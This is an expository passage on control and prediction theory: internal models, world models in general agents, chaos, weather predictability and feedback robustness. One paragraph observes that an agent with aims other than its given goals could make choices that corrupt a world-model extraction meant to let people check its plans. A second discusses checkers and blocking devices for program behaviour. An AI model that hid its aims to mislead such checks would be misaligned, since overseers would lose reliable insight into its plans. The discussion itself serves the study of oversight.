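A controller needs other models to cancel other kinds of disturbance. If the room cools by 1°C an hour, the heater's power has to rise by 10 watts an hour. An integrator that adds 20 watts an hour per degree of error can keep up only if the water stays 0.5°C too cold. A second integrator, which in effect stores the rate of change, removes that error. To cancel a daily cycle of warming and cooling exactly, the controller needs a component that oscillates with a 24-hour period.

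### Can control by error be perfect?

The integrator tests Conant and Ashby's claim that error-controlled regulation "can only be partial". According to Wonham, error feedback together with an internal model reduces the final error to exactly zero, even when the designer has the machine's parameters somewhat wrong. If the bath actually loses 12 watts per degree, the running total settles at 93 watts instead of 50, and the water still reaches 36.5°C.

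Control by cause does much worse here. A controller that measures the room temperature and supplies 10 watts for each degree the room is below the target water temperature will supply 215 watts in the 15°C room. If the true loss is 12 watts per degree, the water settles at about 32.9°C, because the controller does not measure the water temperature and so cannot correct the error. Wonham argues that, under his assumptions, perfect regulation that survives such parameter changes requires both error feedback and an internal model. On this argument, exact results on an imperfectly known machine require error feedback, the method that Conant and Ashby ranked lower.

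Their claim still holds before the water settles, because each new disturbance causes a new error. A constant disturbance causes this error only once, and the error becomes a negligible part of a long enough record. Disturbances that keep changing unpredictably would keep causing errors. As Ashby argued, a controller that acts on error would get no information if its control were perfect, but the integrator needs none as long as the disturbance still matches the integrator's model.

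### What the principle assumes

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues spelled out the assumptions behind the general versions of the principle. They divide the world into an environment that produces disturbances, a controlled system and a controller. Neither the controller nor the controlled system can affect the environment. Weather roughly fits this description, but an opponent who watches the controller and adapts does not. The controller must also ensure that, from any starting state, the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there.

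They consider a further assumption "quite a strong" one, namely that the controller must run by itself once the system is on target, with no influence from the controlled system. The integrator does this when it holds its total at 50 watts. The thermostat with a range of 36 to 37°C does not, because it must keep reading the temperature and switching the heater while the water is in range. So this version of the principle doesn't cover even a familiar controller like the thermostat. Baltieri and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which noise keeps disturbing a system that has some margin for error.

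With these assumptions, they prove that the controller models the whole system, including the environment, the controlled system and itself. A model here is a simplification for which simplifying the system's state and then moving the model forward one step gives the same result as moving the system forward one step and then simplifying. Many states of the system can map to one state of the model. The traditional conclusion, that the controller models only the environment, requires each environment state to occur with exactly one state of the whole system once the system is on target. They find this assumption hard to motivate in practice.

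Thobani objects that even the traditional definition of a model is too broad. When a bicycle rides over bumpy ground, its suspension spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the wheel. If regulation counts as perfect whenever the ground is level, the spring can meet the formal criteria for a model of the terrain, though it predicts nothing. Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent something in the controlled system and help guide behaviour. This objection does not change the engineering result, since a controller still needs the integrator to remove the error, whether or not the integrator counts as a model.

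### Controllers with no visible model

Researchers in artificial life have built many simulated and robotic creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo and colleagues fit such cases into a theorem that covers every successful controller. They define a controller as successful if there is a set of acceptable joint states of controller and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. This is Ashby's condition for the mouse's survival, extended to include the controller's own state.

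An observer can use this set to attribute to the controller, in each of its states, the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. For the thermostat that switches on below 36.2°C and off above 36.8°C, the observer could pair "on" with water between 36 and 36.8°C, and "off" with water between 36.2 and 37°C. In both cases the room is between 6 and 36°C.

These beliefs also update correctly. Suppose the thermostat is off and the reading drops to 36.1°C. Someone with the "off" belief who saw this reading would conclude that the water had just fallen below 36.2°C. The thermostat switches on, and the "on" belief includes that temperature. The "on" belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit a controller to forget information. The general proof works the same way. Since the pair never leaves the set, every environment state that fits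 the old belief, the action and the new reading must also fit the new belief.

Such generality makes some of the beliefs trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open and has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the states where the doorstop works, but that belief never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence. Most controllers fall somewhere in between. The thermostat's belief about the water changes, but its belief that the room is above 6°C does not.

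The observer can also choose a different set of joint states or a different goal, and either choice would give different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. Its main practical use may be to expose assumptions like the one about the room, which nothing in the thermostat checks.

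### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result about agents that can carry out many different instructions. They criticise the good regulator theorem because it counts any deterministic policy as a model, even one that always takes the same action. Their stricter standard requires a world model to approximate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, which is enough to simulate what happens under any plan.

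The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions available and doesn't act at random. It can receive goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. Its choices then determine an estimate of each P with an error of at most

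√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent bets, without examining its internals. Suppose a valve sometimes jams when a robot turns it. The robot is offered a choice between turning the valve 100 times with at most r jams and turning it 100 times with more than r jams. A very capable robot will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If it prefers "more than r" for every r up to 29 and "at most r" from 30 onwards, it acts as though the valve jams about 30 percent of the time.

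For an event with a probability of 10 percent and an agent within 10 percent of the best possible success rate, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.1 with 21 sub-goals and 0.01 with 2,001. So an agent that is reliable over long sequences must have accurate information about common events. But for a rare event, such as a breakdown with a probability of one in a thousand, the maximum error with 2,001 sub-goals is slightly more than the probability itself, so the agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the breakdown can happen.

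Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length of the goals the agent could handle. This result is encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

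The result does not hold if the agent only has to look one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices can be optimal for immediate goals without revealing anything about the probabilities. Such an agent, much like a thermostat, only has to pick the action most likely to work, without estimating how likely that is.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents. The model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. These models also need not capture cause and effect. An agent can pursue new goals while knowing only that two quantities change together, but Richens and colleagues point out that it needs to know which causes which to adapt to changes in the environment itself.

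They suggest that people could extract such a model from an agent that understands its surroundings better than they do, and use the model to check the agent's plans. This would help people oversee a machine in an environment they can't model themselves. However, the method infers probabilities from the agent's choices by assuming that it competently pursues the goals it is given. An agent with other aims could choose differently, and the estimates would then be wrong.

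### How detailed the model must be

None of these theorems requires a controller to reproduce the inner workings of its machine. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the same view of AI systems, that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. To keep the bath water within a degree, the controller needs little more than the fact that the heater warms it. To hold the water at exactly 36.5°C through a cold spell, it also needs a stored number, and to cancel the daily cycle, it needs an oscillator. If the controller had to follow any sequence of temperatures the owner ordered, and do so nearly as well as possible, it would need good estimates of how the water responds to each setting from each temperature.

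The amount of detail a controller's model needs therefore depends mostly on the range of tasks, how far ahead they reach and how exact the results have to be. A complicated machine with one modest task may need a smaller model than a simple machine that has to follow any order. A small model may be enough to keep a few quantities within bounds, but is less likely to be enough if the machine has to carry out long, varied plans and someone wants to check each plan in advance.

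Like Ashby's law, these theorems start from someone's list of the machine's possible states. If the pump can also leak and the list omits leaks, the proof is still valid, but the controller has no response to a leak.

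## How far ahead complex systems can be predicted

A forecaster with a complete list of a machine's possible states may still have no idea which one it will be in next week, for any of four reasons. A small error in measuring the starting state may grow until the forecast is useless. The forecaster's model may be slightly wrong. The behavior of some systems can be found only by running them step by step. And for some questions about computer programs, no general method always gives the answer. The distinction matters because better instruments reduce only the measurement error, and a faster computer helps little if the model is wrong.

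### Errors that grow

The logistic map is one of the simplest systems in which small errors grow. It calculates each value from the one before:

x′ = r x(1 − x)

Biologists use the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), as a crude model of an insect population, where x is the population as a fraction of some maximum and r sets how fast it grows. At r = 3.9, a population that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and 0.869, and it keeps changing without settling into a cycle.

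Take two populations with almost the same x. One step multiplies the gap between them by about r|1 − 2x|, which is 3.7 when x is 0.975 but close to zero when x is near 0.5. Over many steps, the gap grows by an average factor of about e^0.5, or 1.65, per step. The exponent, 0.5 here, is the rate of error growth, λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After n steps, an initial error has grown to about e^(λn) times its original size. Setting this equal to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for n, gives the prediction horizon:

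n = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, the prediction horizon is 2 × ln(100,000), or about 23 steps. An instrument a thousand times more accurate adds only 2 × ln(1,000), or about 14 steps. Doubling the tolerance adds between one and two steps. The formula gives an average, since errors grow faster from some starting values than from others. It holds only while the error is small.

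An error in the model has a similar effect. Suppose the forecaster measures the start perfectly but uses r = 3.9001 when the true value is 3.9. The forecast is wrong by up to 0.000025 after one step, and this error then grows as a measurement error would. It reaches 0.1 after roughly 17 steps, and measuring x more precisely cannot extend the horizon beyond that. Judd and Smith (2001) point out that a forecaster with a perfect model and the true state could predict perfectly for all time, but that in practice the model and the estimate of the state are both imperfect. Model errors and state errors are hard to tell apart because either one makes the forecast drift away from what happens.

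### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that if a system follows fixed rules, stays within a bounded region and never settles into repeating itself, two states that differ imperceptibly can develop into very different ones. He solved three simplified equations for convection in a heated fluid and found that every solution was unstable in this way. Since nobody can observe the atmosphere without error, he concluded that acceptable forecasts of its exact state in the distant future may well be impossible.

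Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere can be predicted only up to a fixed limit, which smaller initial errors cannot extend. If weather errors instead doubled every three days whatever their size, observations ten times as accurate would add ten days to the forecast horizon, and observations a thousand times as accurate would add thirty.

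Lorenz's argument depends on errors growing faster at smaller scales and then spreading to larger ones. As a made-up example, suppose an error takes four days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, two days to reach those half-sized systems from systems a quarter of the largest size, one day for the step below that, and so on. The error then reaches the largest systems in less than 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days, however small the scale on which it starts. In Lorenz's own model, forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for cumulus clouds, a few days for cyclone-sized systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

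Lorenz's theory that predictability has a finite limit is widely accepted, but the model behind it is not. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a type of turbulence that critics consider a poor match for those equations. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues also see a tension between the finite limit and known mathematical results on two-dimensional flow.

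Later evidence for a limit comes mostly from detailed simulations. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) used ICON, a conventional physics-based weather model. They started several runs from slightly different states and measured how long the runs took to drift apart by a set amount, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. This time, the prediction horizon, lengthened steadily as they cut the initial differences from today's level of uncertainty to a tenth of it, as the logarithmic formula predicts. Further cuts helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

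The usual estimate of two weeks came from an early computer model rather than from Lorenz's theory. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim add that more realistic models have raised the estimate only modestly, to about 15 to 20 days, depending on the region and the method.

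### A month of skill, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim report much longer forecasts using GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. They ran it from a recorded starting state, compared the result with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts met the usual standard of useful skill for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

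Nobody can make such a forecast in advance, because the adjustment uses the weather it is meant to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that suitable starting states exist. They reason that a model could hardly follow the real atmosphere for a month from any starting state unless at least the atmosphere's large patterns were predictable for that long.

This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the 33 days barely exceed the 32 days used in the fit. Other forecasts, fitted to only 14 days of weather, kept some advantage until about day 30. But the fit had already brought them close to the real weather on day 14, and an ordinary forecast starting that day would also have skill for about two weeks.

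The adjusted starts may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, against 62 percent in GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they also tried adjusting a small part of GraphCast instead of the starting state. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76 percent, almost the same as the 79 percent from adjusting the start. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87 percent.

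A good fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. As a partial remedy, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The improvement from the new starting states alone then fell from 79 to 31 percent for GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 percent for Pangu-Weather. So more than half of GraphCast's apparent gain seems to have been specific to that model. Vonich and Hakim now say the day-by-day result makes them less sure that the 30-day fits reveal a longer prediction limit.

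Another reason for caution is that AI weather models don't seem to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023), Pangu-Weather ran from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. After three days, the measure of the difference between its runs was five orders of magnitude smaller than for ICON. In the 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, and none reproduced the effect consistently. A few seemed to have a prediction limit, but it came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two of the models when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Both studies used a single starting date in June 2021 and compared the AI models with another model instead of the atmosphere.

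Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that four newer AI models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the rapid growth of differences at small scales. The evidence is thin because, at a scale of 400 kilometres, three of the models started with differences that were already as large as they could get. Only the fourth model could have shown fast growth, and it did not.

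### Why leaving things out can improve a forecast

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute both the skill of AI weather models and the slow growth of their errors to what the training data leave out. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained one network on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, and another with the same architecture on the full data. The network trained on less data forecast the slow variables with about a seventh of the other's error, and small errors in its forecasts grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy atmosphere.

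Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. Its developers trained separate versions that move forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version showed much faster growth of tiny errors, closer to ICON's, and lasted only 2.0 days. (The difference also reflects how many steps each version has to take, so it is a less clean test than the toy atmosphere.)

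Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks learn the average effect of small, fast motions on large ones without also learning how those motions amplify errors. This is useful for predicting only the large patterns, but it makes a model's own error growth a poor guide to how far ahead its forecasts are reliable. Putting the AI model's slow error growth rate into the horizon formula would lead to the conclusion that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely, whereas the physical simulations suggest a limit of about two weeks.

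### Systems without a shortcut

A forecaster can know a system's rules and starting state exactly, with no measurement error to grow over time, and still have to do a lot of work to predict what it will do. One example is rule 110, a cellular automaton made up of a row of black or white cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. A cell turns white if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white, or if it and both its neighbours are black. Otherwise it turns black.

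Some cellular automata can be predicted without running every step. If each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, the row after a million steps is the original row moved a million places to the left. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many other automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their later states with substantially less work than running every step. Rule 110 is a likely example because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report Wolfram's suggestion that irreducible systems in nature explain why people seem unable to model and understand complex systems.

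A faster computer can still predict an irreducible automaton, but it has to simulate every step. If it runs an exact copy a thousand times faster, it will have computed step 1,000 by the time the original has taken one step. An exact copy of a natural system is hard to get, because measurements and models contain errors.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that a coarser description can make an irreducible automaton predictable. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a new rule for the blocks. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), simplifying the cells and then running the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying. Baltieri and colleagues used the same condition to define a model.

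A simple example shows how a system can be predicted without tracking every part. Suppose a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. The cells are grouped in pairs, and a pair counts as black only if both its cells are black. After two steps of the original rule, a pair is black exactly when it and both neighbouring pairs were black at the start. The pairs therefore follow the same rule as the cells, with half as many units and half as many steps. Predicting the pairs doesn't require knowing which cells in a white pair are white.

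That rule was easy to predict anyway. More surprisingly, Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse descriptions for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including rule 110, which became much simpler. *Prediction* (2010) treats this as a reply to Wolfram and compares it to physics, which works because physicists need only approximate answers. The motion of each of the roughly 10^25 molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but people can still predict the air pressure.

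The reply is limited because a coarse description may itself be irreducible, and because Israeli and Goldenfeld's method doesn't let the user choose what it keeps. A rule about blocks of cells doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular cell is black. For control, the coarse description must still predict the essential variables.

### Questions no general checker can answer

Questions with no time limit, such as whether a program will ever send a certain command, are another obstacle to prediction. In his 1951 doctoral thesis, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not to the text of its code, so an algorithm can still easily check whether the code contains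 the word "open".

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output the command OPEN to a valve. If one existed, it could also tell whether any program P eventually stops. A programmer could write a second program, Q, that runs P, discards P's output and then outputs OPEN. Q would output OPEN exactly when P stops, so checking Q would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

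People can still check particular programs. If P only adds two numbers, it obviously stops and Q outputs OPEN. The theorem rules out a single method that gives a correct answer for every program. A checker can avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by rejecting some harmless programs along with the harmful ones. Designers can also accept only programs that are easy to check, such as those whose loops all have a fixed number of repetitions. Or they can install a device that blocks the OPEN command, so it no longer matters whether the program sends it. These options matter for the claim that computability theory makes AI uncontrollable.

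The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so without outside input it must eventually stop or repeat itself. In principle, someone could wait to see which, but a gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 states, so waiting is seldom practical. Running a program can show that it outputs OPEN, but a year without that output doesn't show that it never will.

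### Paths, statistics and bounds

Each obstacle affects forecasts of a system's exact path, its long-run statistics and its bounds differently:

| Obstacle | Exact path | Statistics | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the starting state | Predictable up to the horizon | Often predictable | Hold if proved for every possible start |
| Error in the model | Predictable for a limited time, even from a perfect start | Often roughly right, sometimes badly wrong | Hold if they allow for the error |
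| No shortcut | Predictable only by running a faster copy | Sometimes predictable from a coarse description | Sometimes provable from the rule |
| No general checker | Predictable for a fixed number of steps | Can be estimated by testing | Provable for some programs, or enforced by design |

In the logistic map, the range of x can be predicted even when its path cannot. Because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, no value after the first can exceed 3.9/4 = 0.975. The lowest value that can follow is 0.095, which comes right after 0.975. Once x is between these limits, it stays there, wherever it started. Lorenz proved a similar result for a class of simplified fluid systems. When the motion in these systems becomes too strong, friction and heat loss outweigh the driving forces, so every path ends up trapped in a bounded region.

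Some averages can be predicted just as reliably. Each step multiplies x by 3.9(1 − x), so the product of these factors over 1,000 steps is the last value of x divided by the first, which must lie between about 0.1 and 10. The geometric mean of 1 − x over those steps must therefore be within a quarter of a percent of 1/3.9, or about 0.256. The error of 0.0001 in r that ruined the forecast after 17 steps changes this mean by about one part in 39,000.

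Other statistics are more sensitive to small errors. At r = 3.82 the population jumps among many values, but at 3.83 it settles into a cycle of three, so a small error in r can lead to a completely wrong prediction of which values are common. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, noted that people may be able to predict how the statistics of weather would respond to a doubling of carbon dioxide even if they can't predict the weather on any given day. He also warned that some systems keep one set of statistics for a long time and then switch to another, and that the climate may do this between ice ages and warmer periods. A long, steady record from such a system is little help in predicting when it will switch.

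A bound can hold even when the model is too inaccurate for an exact forecast. Suppose the forecaster knows only that r is between 3.85 and 3.95 and may change at every step. An error of 0.05 in r can ruin a forecast of the path within about five steps, but x still stays between 0.047 and 0.988. The bound fails if r can rise above 4, because x can then exceed 1, after which the formula gives negative values that decrease without limit.

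Each cell in Rule 110 responds only to itself and its immediate neighbours, so we know without simulation that a change in one cell can't affect another 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps. For an ordinary program, testing can replace proof if occasional failures are acceptable. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs cause no failure within the time allowed, the failure rate on inputs chosen the same way is probably below one in a thousand. This estimate doesn't cover inputs chosen deliberately to cause a failure.

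A controller may need a much shorter forecast than any of these. If it can measure and correct x after every step, it only has to predict one step ahead, which is how feedback can hold even a chaotic system steady.

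## Automatic control with a simplified model

Nobody can forecast the insect population in the logistic map more than a few dozen steps ahead, but a controller that makes small changes to r can hold it at one value indefinitely. The controller's model consists of three numbers, and the controller works only near that value and only while those numbers are roughly right. Control engineers have worked out how wrong a model can be before feedback fails, and in some cases a controller that is ideal in theory tolerates almost no error in its model.

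### Holding a chaotic system steady

At r = 3.9, a population of 1 − 1/3.9, or 0.744, reproduces itself exactly, but this fixed point is unstable. The slope of the map there is 2 − 3.9 = −1.9, so each step nearly doubles a small deviation and reverses its sign. A population that starts at 0.754, which is 0.01 too high, goes to 0.724 and then 0.779.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to cancel such a deviation by slightly changing one parameter of the system, which here is r. Near the fixed point, raising r by Δr raises the next value by about 0.19Δr. If the current deviation is δ, the next one is therefore about

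−1.9δ + 0.19Δr.

This is zero when Δr is about 10δ. For a deviation of 0.01, the controller raises r from 3.9 to 4.0 for one step. The next deviation is less than 0.001, and the one after that is less than 0.00001. From then on, r hardly has to change.

The controller uses only the position of the fixed point, the slope there and the effect of r, and it never predicts more than one step ahead. An experimenter can estimate all three numbers from records of the system's behaviour without knowing its equations. The method also works for unstable cycles. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these, and the experimenter can choose which one the controller holds. Ott and colleagues considered this an advantage of chaos, because small adjustments can switch a chaotic system between very different patterns, whereas a system in a stable cycle would need large ones.

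The method works only in a small region. If r may change by at most 0.1, the controller can cancel deviations of up to about 0.01. Outside that range, it leaves r at 3.9 and waits for the population to enter the strip between 0.734 and 0.754, which typically takes dozens of steps. Halving the permitted change in r halves the width of the strip and roughly doubles the average wait. *The control of chaos*, a review of such methods, discusses "targeting", or steering the system into the small region instead of waiting for it to arrive. Without targeting, the method is unsuitable for a machine that can do damage while the controller waits.

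Noise can also push the system out of the region. Ott and colleagues simulated a chaotic map with two variables for 1,500 steps with random disturbances. The system spent most of its time near the fixed point, but occasionally it broke away and moved chaotically until it came back. These departures were rarer when the noise was weaker.

Within months, physicists tried the method in a laboratory on a thin magnetic ribbon that bent chaotically in an oscillating magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon, but by making small changes to the field they held it in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles. They could switch between the two at will.

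### How much information control takes

The controller's measurements can be very coarse. Suppose it can only locate the deviation within a certain interval. One step later, that interval is 1.9 times as wide. If the sensor then reports which half contains the deviation, the remaining interval is 0.95 times the original width, and the controller can centre it on the fixed point. One bit per step is therefore enough to shrink the deviation, as long as the sensor and the controller both keep track of the interval.

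The data-rate theorem gives the exact minimum for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit it to the engineers Nair and Evans. The rate R in bits per step must satisfy

R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|,

where the ηᵢ are the system's unstable growth factors. For a single factor of 1.9, the minimum is about 0.93 bits per step. The sensor could therefore skip one message in every 14. The uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.9¹⁴, or about 7,990, over 14 steps, and 13 one-bit messages can distinguish 8,192 cases.

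*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves a version for a system that also receives a random disturbance at every step. A controller that receives one of M possible messages at each step can keep the average size of the deviation bounded if and only if M is greater than the growth factor. Two possible messages are enough for a growth factor of 1.9, and three for 2.5. The controller has to remember past messages to interpret new ones, because the interval widens after a large disturbance and narrows again later.

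Controlling an unstable system requires a continuing supply of information even if nothing disturbs the system from outside, because the system keeps magnifying the small, unmeasured errors that also limit the prediction horizon. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which the controller must receive information about these errors, and any higher rate is sufficient to control a linear system. Ashby's law gives neither this rate nor a guarantee that control will succeed.

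Deviations that shrink on their own do not raise the minimum rate. If a machine has a thousand independent variables and only two are unstable, with growth factors of 1.9 and 3, the controller needs just over 2.5 bits per step. But the theorem guarantees only that the deviations stay bounded. They may still far exceed the limits on the essential variables when the rate is close to the minimum.

### How wrong the model can be

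The rule Δr = 10δ depends on an estimate of how strongly r affects the population. If the true effect is m times the estimate, the next deviation is about 1.9(m − 1)δ, which is smaller than δ when m is between 0.47 and 1.53. The true effect can therefore be about 50% larger or smaller than the estimate, and the deviation will still die out, though over several steps instead of one. Feedback works despite the error because each new measurement includes the results of the last faulty correction.

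A loop's gain margin is the range over which its corrections can be too weak or too strong before the loop becomes unstable. The margin shrinks as the machine becomes more unstable. With a growth factor of 10 instead of 1.9, the corrections would have to be within 10 percent of the right size.

Delay also reduces the margin. If the controller of the logistic map can respond only to the previous step's deviation, its corrections must be about half as large and in the opposite direction, because the deviation has since reversed sign. Their size can then be off by only about 5 percent. For machines that run continuously, engineers describe the tolerance for delay as a phase margin, the extra lag at which the loop's own corrections would sustain an oscillation. They measure it in degrees of a cycle, so a margin of 45° at one cycle per second allows an extra delay of an eighth of a second. Gunter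 Stein's *Respect the Unstable* (2003), first given as a lecture in 1989, cites a military standard for aircraft that requires a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of a factor of two.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a given linear model, meaning the one that minimises a weighted total of squared errors and control effort. If the controller can measure all the machine's variables, the optimal design always has good stability margins. It tolerates corrections that are half as strong as intended or many times stronger, or an extra lag of 60°.

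Most machines have sensors for only some of their variables. Designers therefore add a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest by running a model of the machine and correcting it against the measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the controller and filter together have no guaranteed margins.

Doyle proved this with one example, an unstable machine with two variables and a sensor for only one of them. The optimal design depends on q, the weight the designer gives to errors, and σ, the assumed strength of the disturbances. These determine two numbers,

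f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d × f).

When q and σ are both 60, d and f are both 10, so an actuator 1 percent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ can make this margin arbitrarily small. Even with the smallest values, the actuator can be only about 6 percent stronger than expected before the loop becomes unstable.

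The filter is a weak point because it predicts the effect of each command from the assumed strength of the actuator. If that figure is wrong, the controller acts on wrong estimates. Doyle noted that engineers often gave errors more weight, or assumed stronger disturbances, hoping to make a controller less sensitive. In his example, both changes reduced the margin.

Many optimal controllers have good margins, but Doyle's example shows that designers have to check each one. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, so that it relies less on the model. Even in his example, if the designer assumes very strong noise entering at the actuator, the loop can tolerate an actuator anywhere from half to more than a hundred times its assumed strength. However, the filter then follows the measurements more closely, so more of the sensor's noise reaches the actuator.

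### The cost of suppressing disturbances

Better design can't remove every limit on feedback. Engineers define a loop's sensitivity at each frequency, S, as the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller running divided by its size without it. A sensitivity of 0.5 means the controller halves the effect, and 2 means it doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode found that for a stable machine, the logarithm of sensitivity adds up to zero over all frequencies. A later version covers unstable machines:

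- Stable: ∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0
- Unstable: ∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

Here ω is frequency in radians per second, and the pᵢ describe the unstable modes, each of which grows at rate Re(pᵢ). The equations hold for any controller that stabilises the machine, provided the machine and controller both respond only weakly to very fast signals. A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others. For an unstable machine, the amplification must outweigh the suppression.

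Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but can't get rid of it. In theory, the designer could spread it so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it hardly mattered. Stein objected that this requires precise control of the loop at high frequencies, where models of real machines become inaccurate. Structures bend, actuators lag and computers take time to calculate. He called the range in which the model is reliable the available bandwidth, and nearly all the dirt has to fit within it.

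For example, suppose the available bandwidth is 50 radians per second, and the controller has to halve disturbances below 10 radians per second. If the machine is stable, the controller must amplify disturbances between 10 and 50 by an average factor of about 1.2. If the machine has an unstable mode that grows at a rate of 6 per second, the factor is 1.9.

Stein used the same calculation to explain why short sticks are harder to balance than long ones. A stick of length L falls away from vertical at a rate of √(g/L), or about 3.1 per second for a one-metre stick and 6.3 for a 25-centimetre one. He put a person's available bandwidth at about two cycles per second. By his formula, even the best controller with that bandwidth has to amplify disturbances by a factor of about 2.2 for the long stick and 4.8 for the short one. With such high sensitivity, small errors can make the loop unstable.

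The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. At some speeds its unstable mode grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling a deviation in just over a tenth of a second. Bending in the fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that any controller with the desired performance had to amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. The best phase margin he found was about 35°, short of the 45° required by the standard. Several teams had used modern design methods without noticing this limit until late in the project, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the standard. Stein suggested as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate of the instability.

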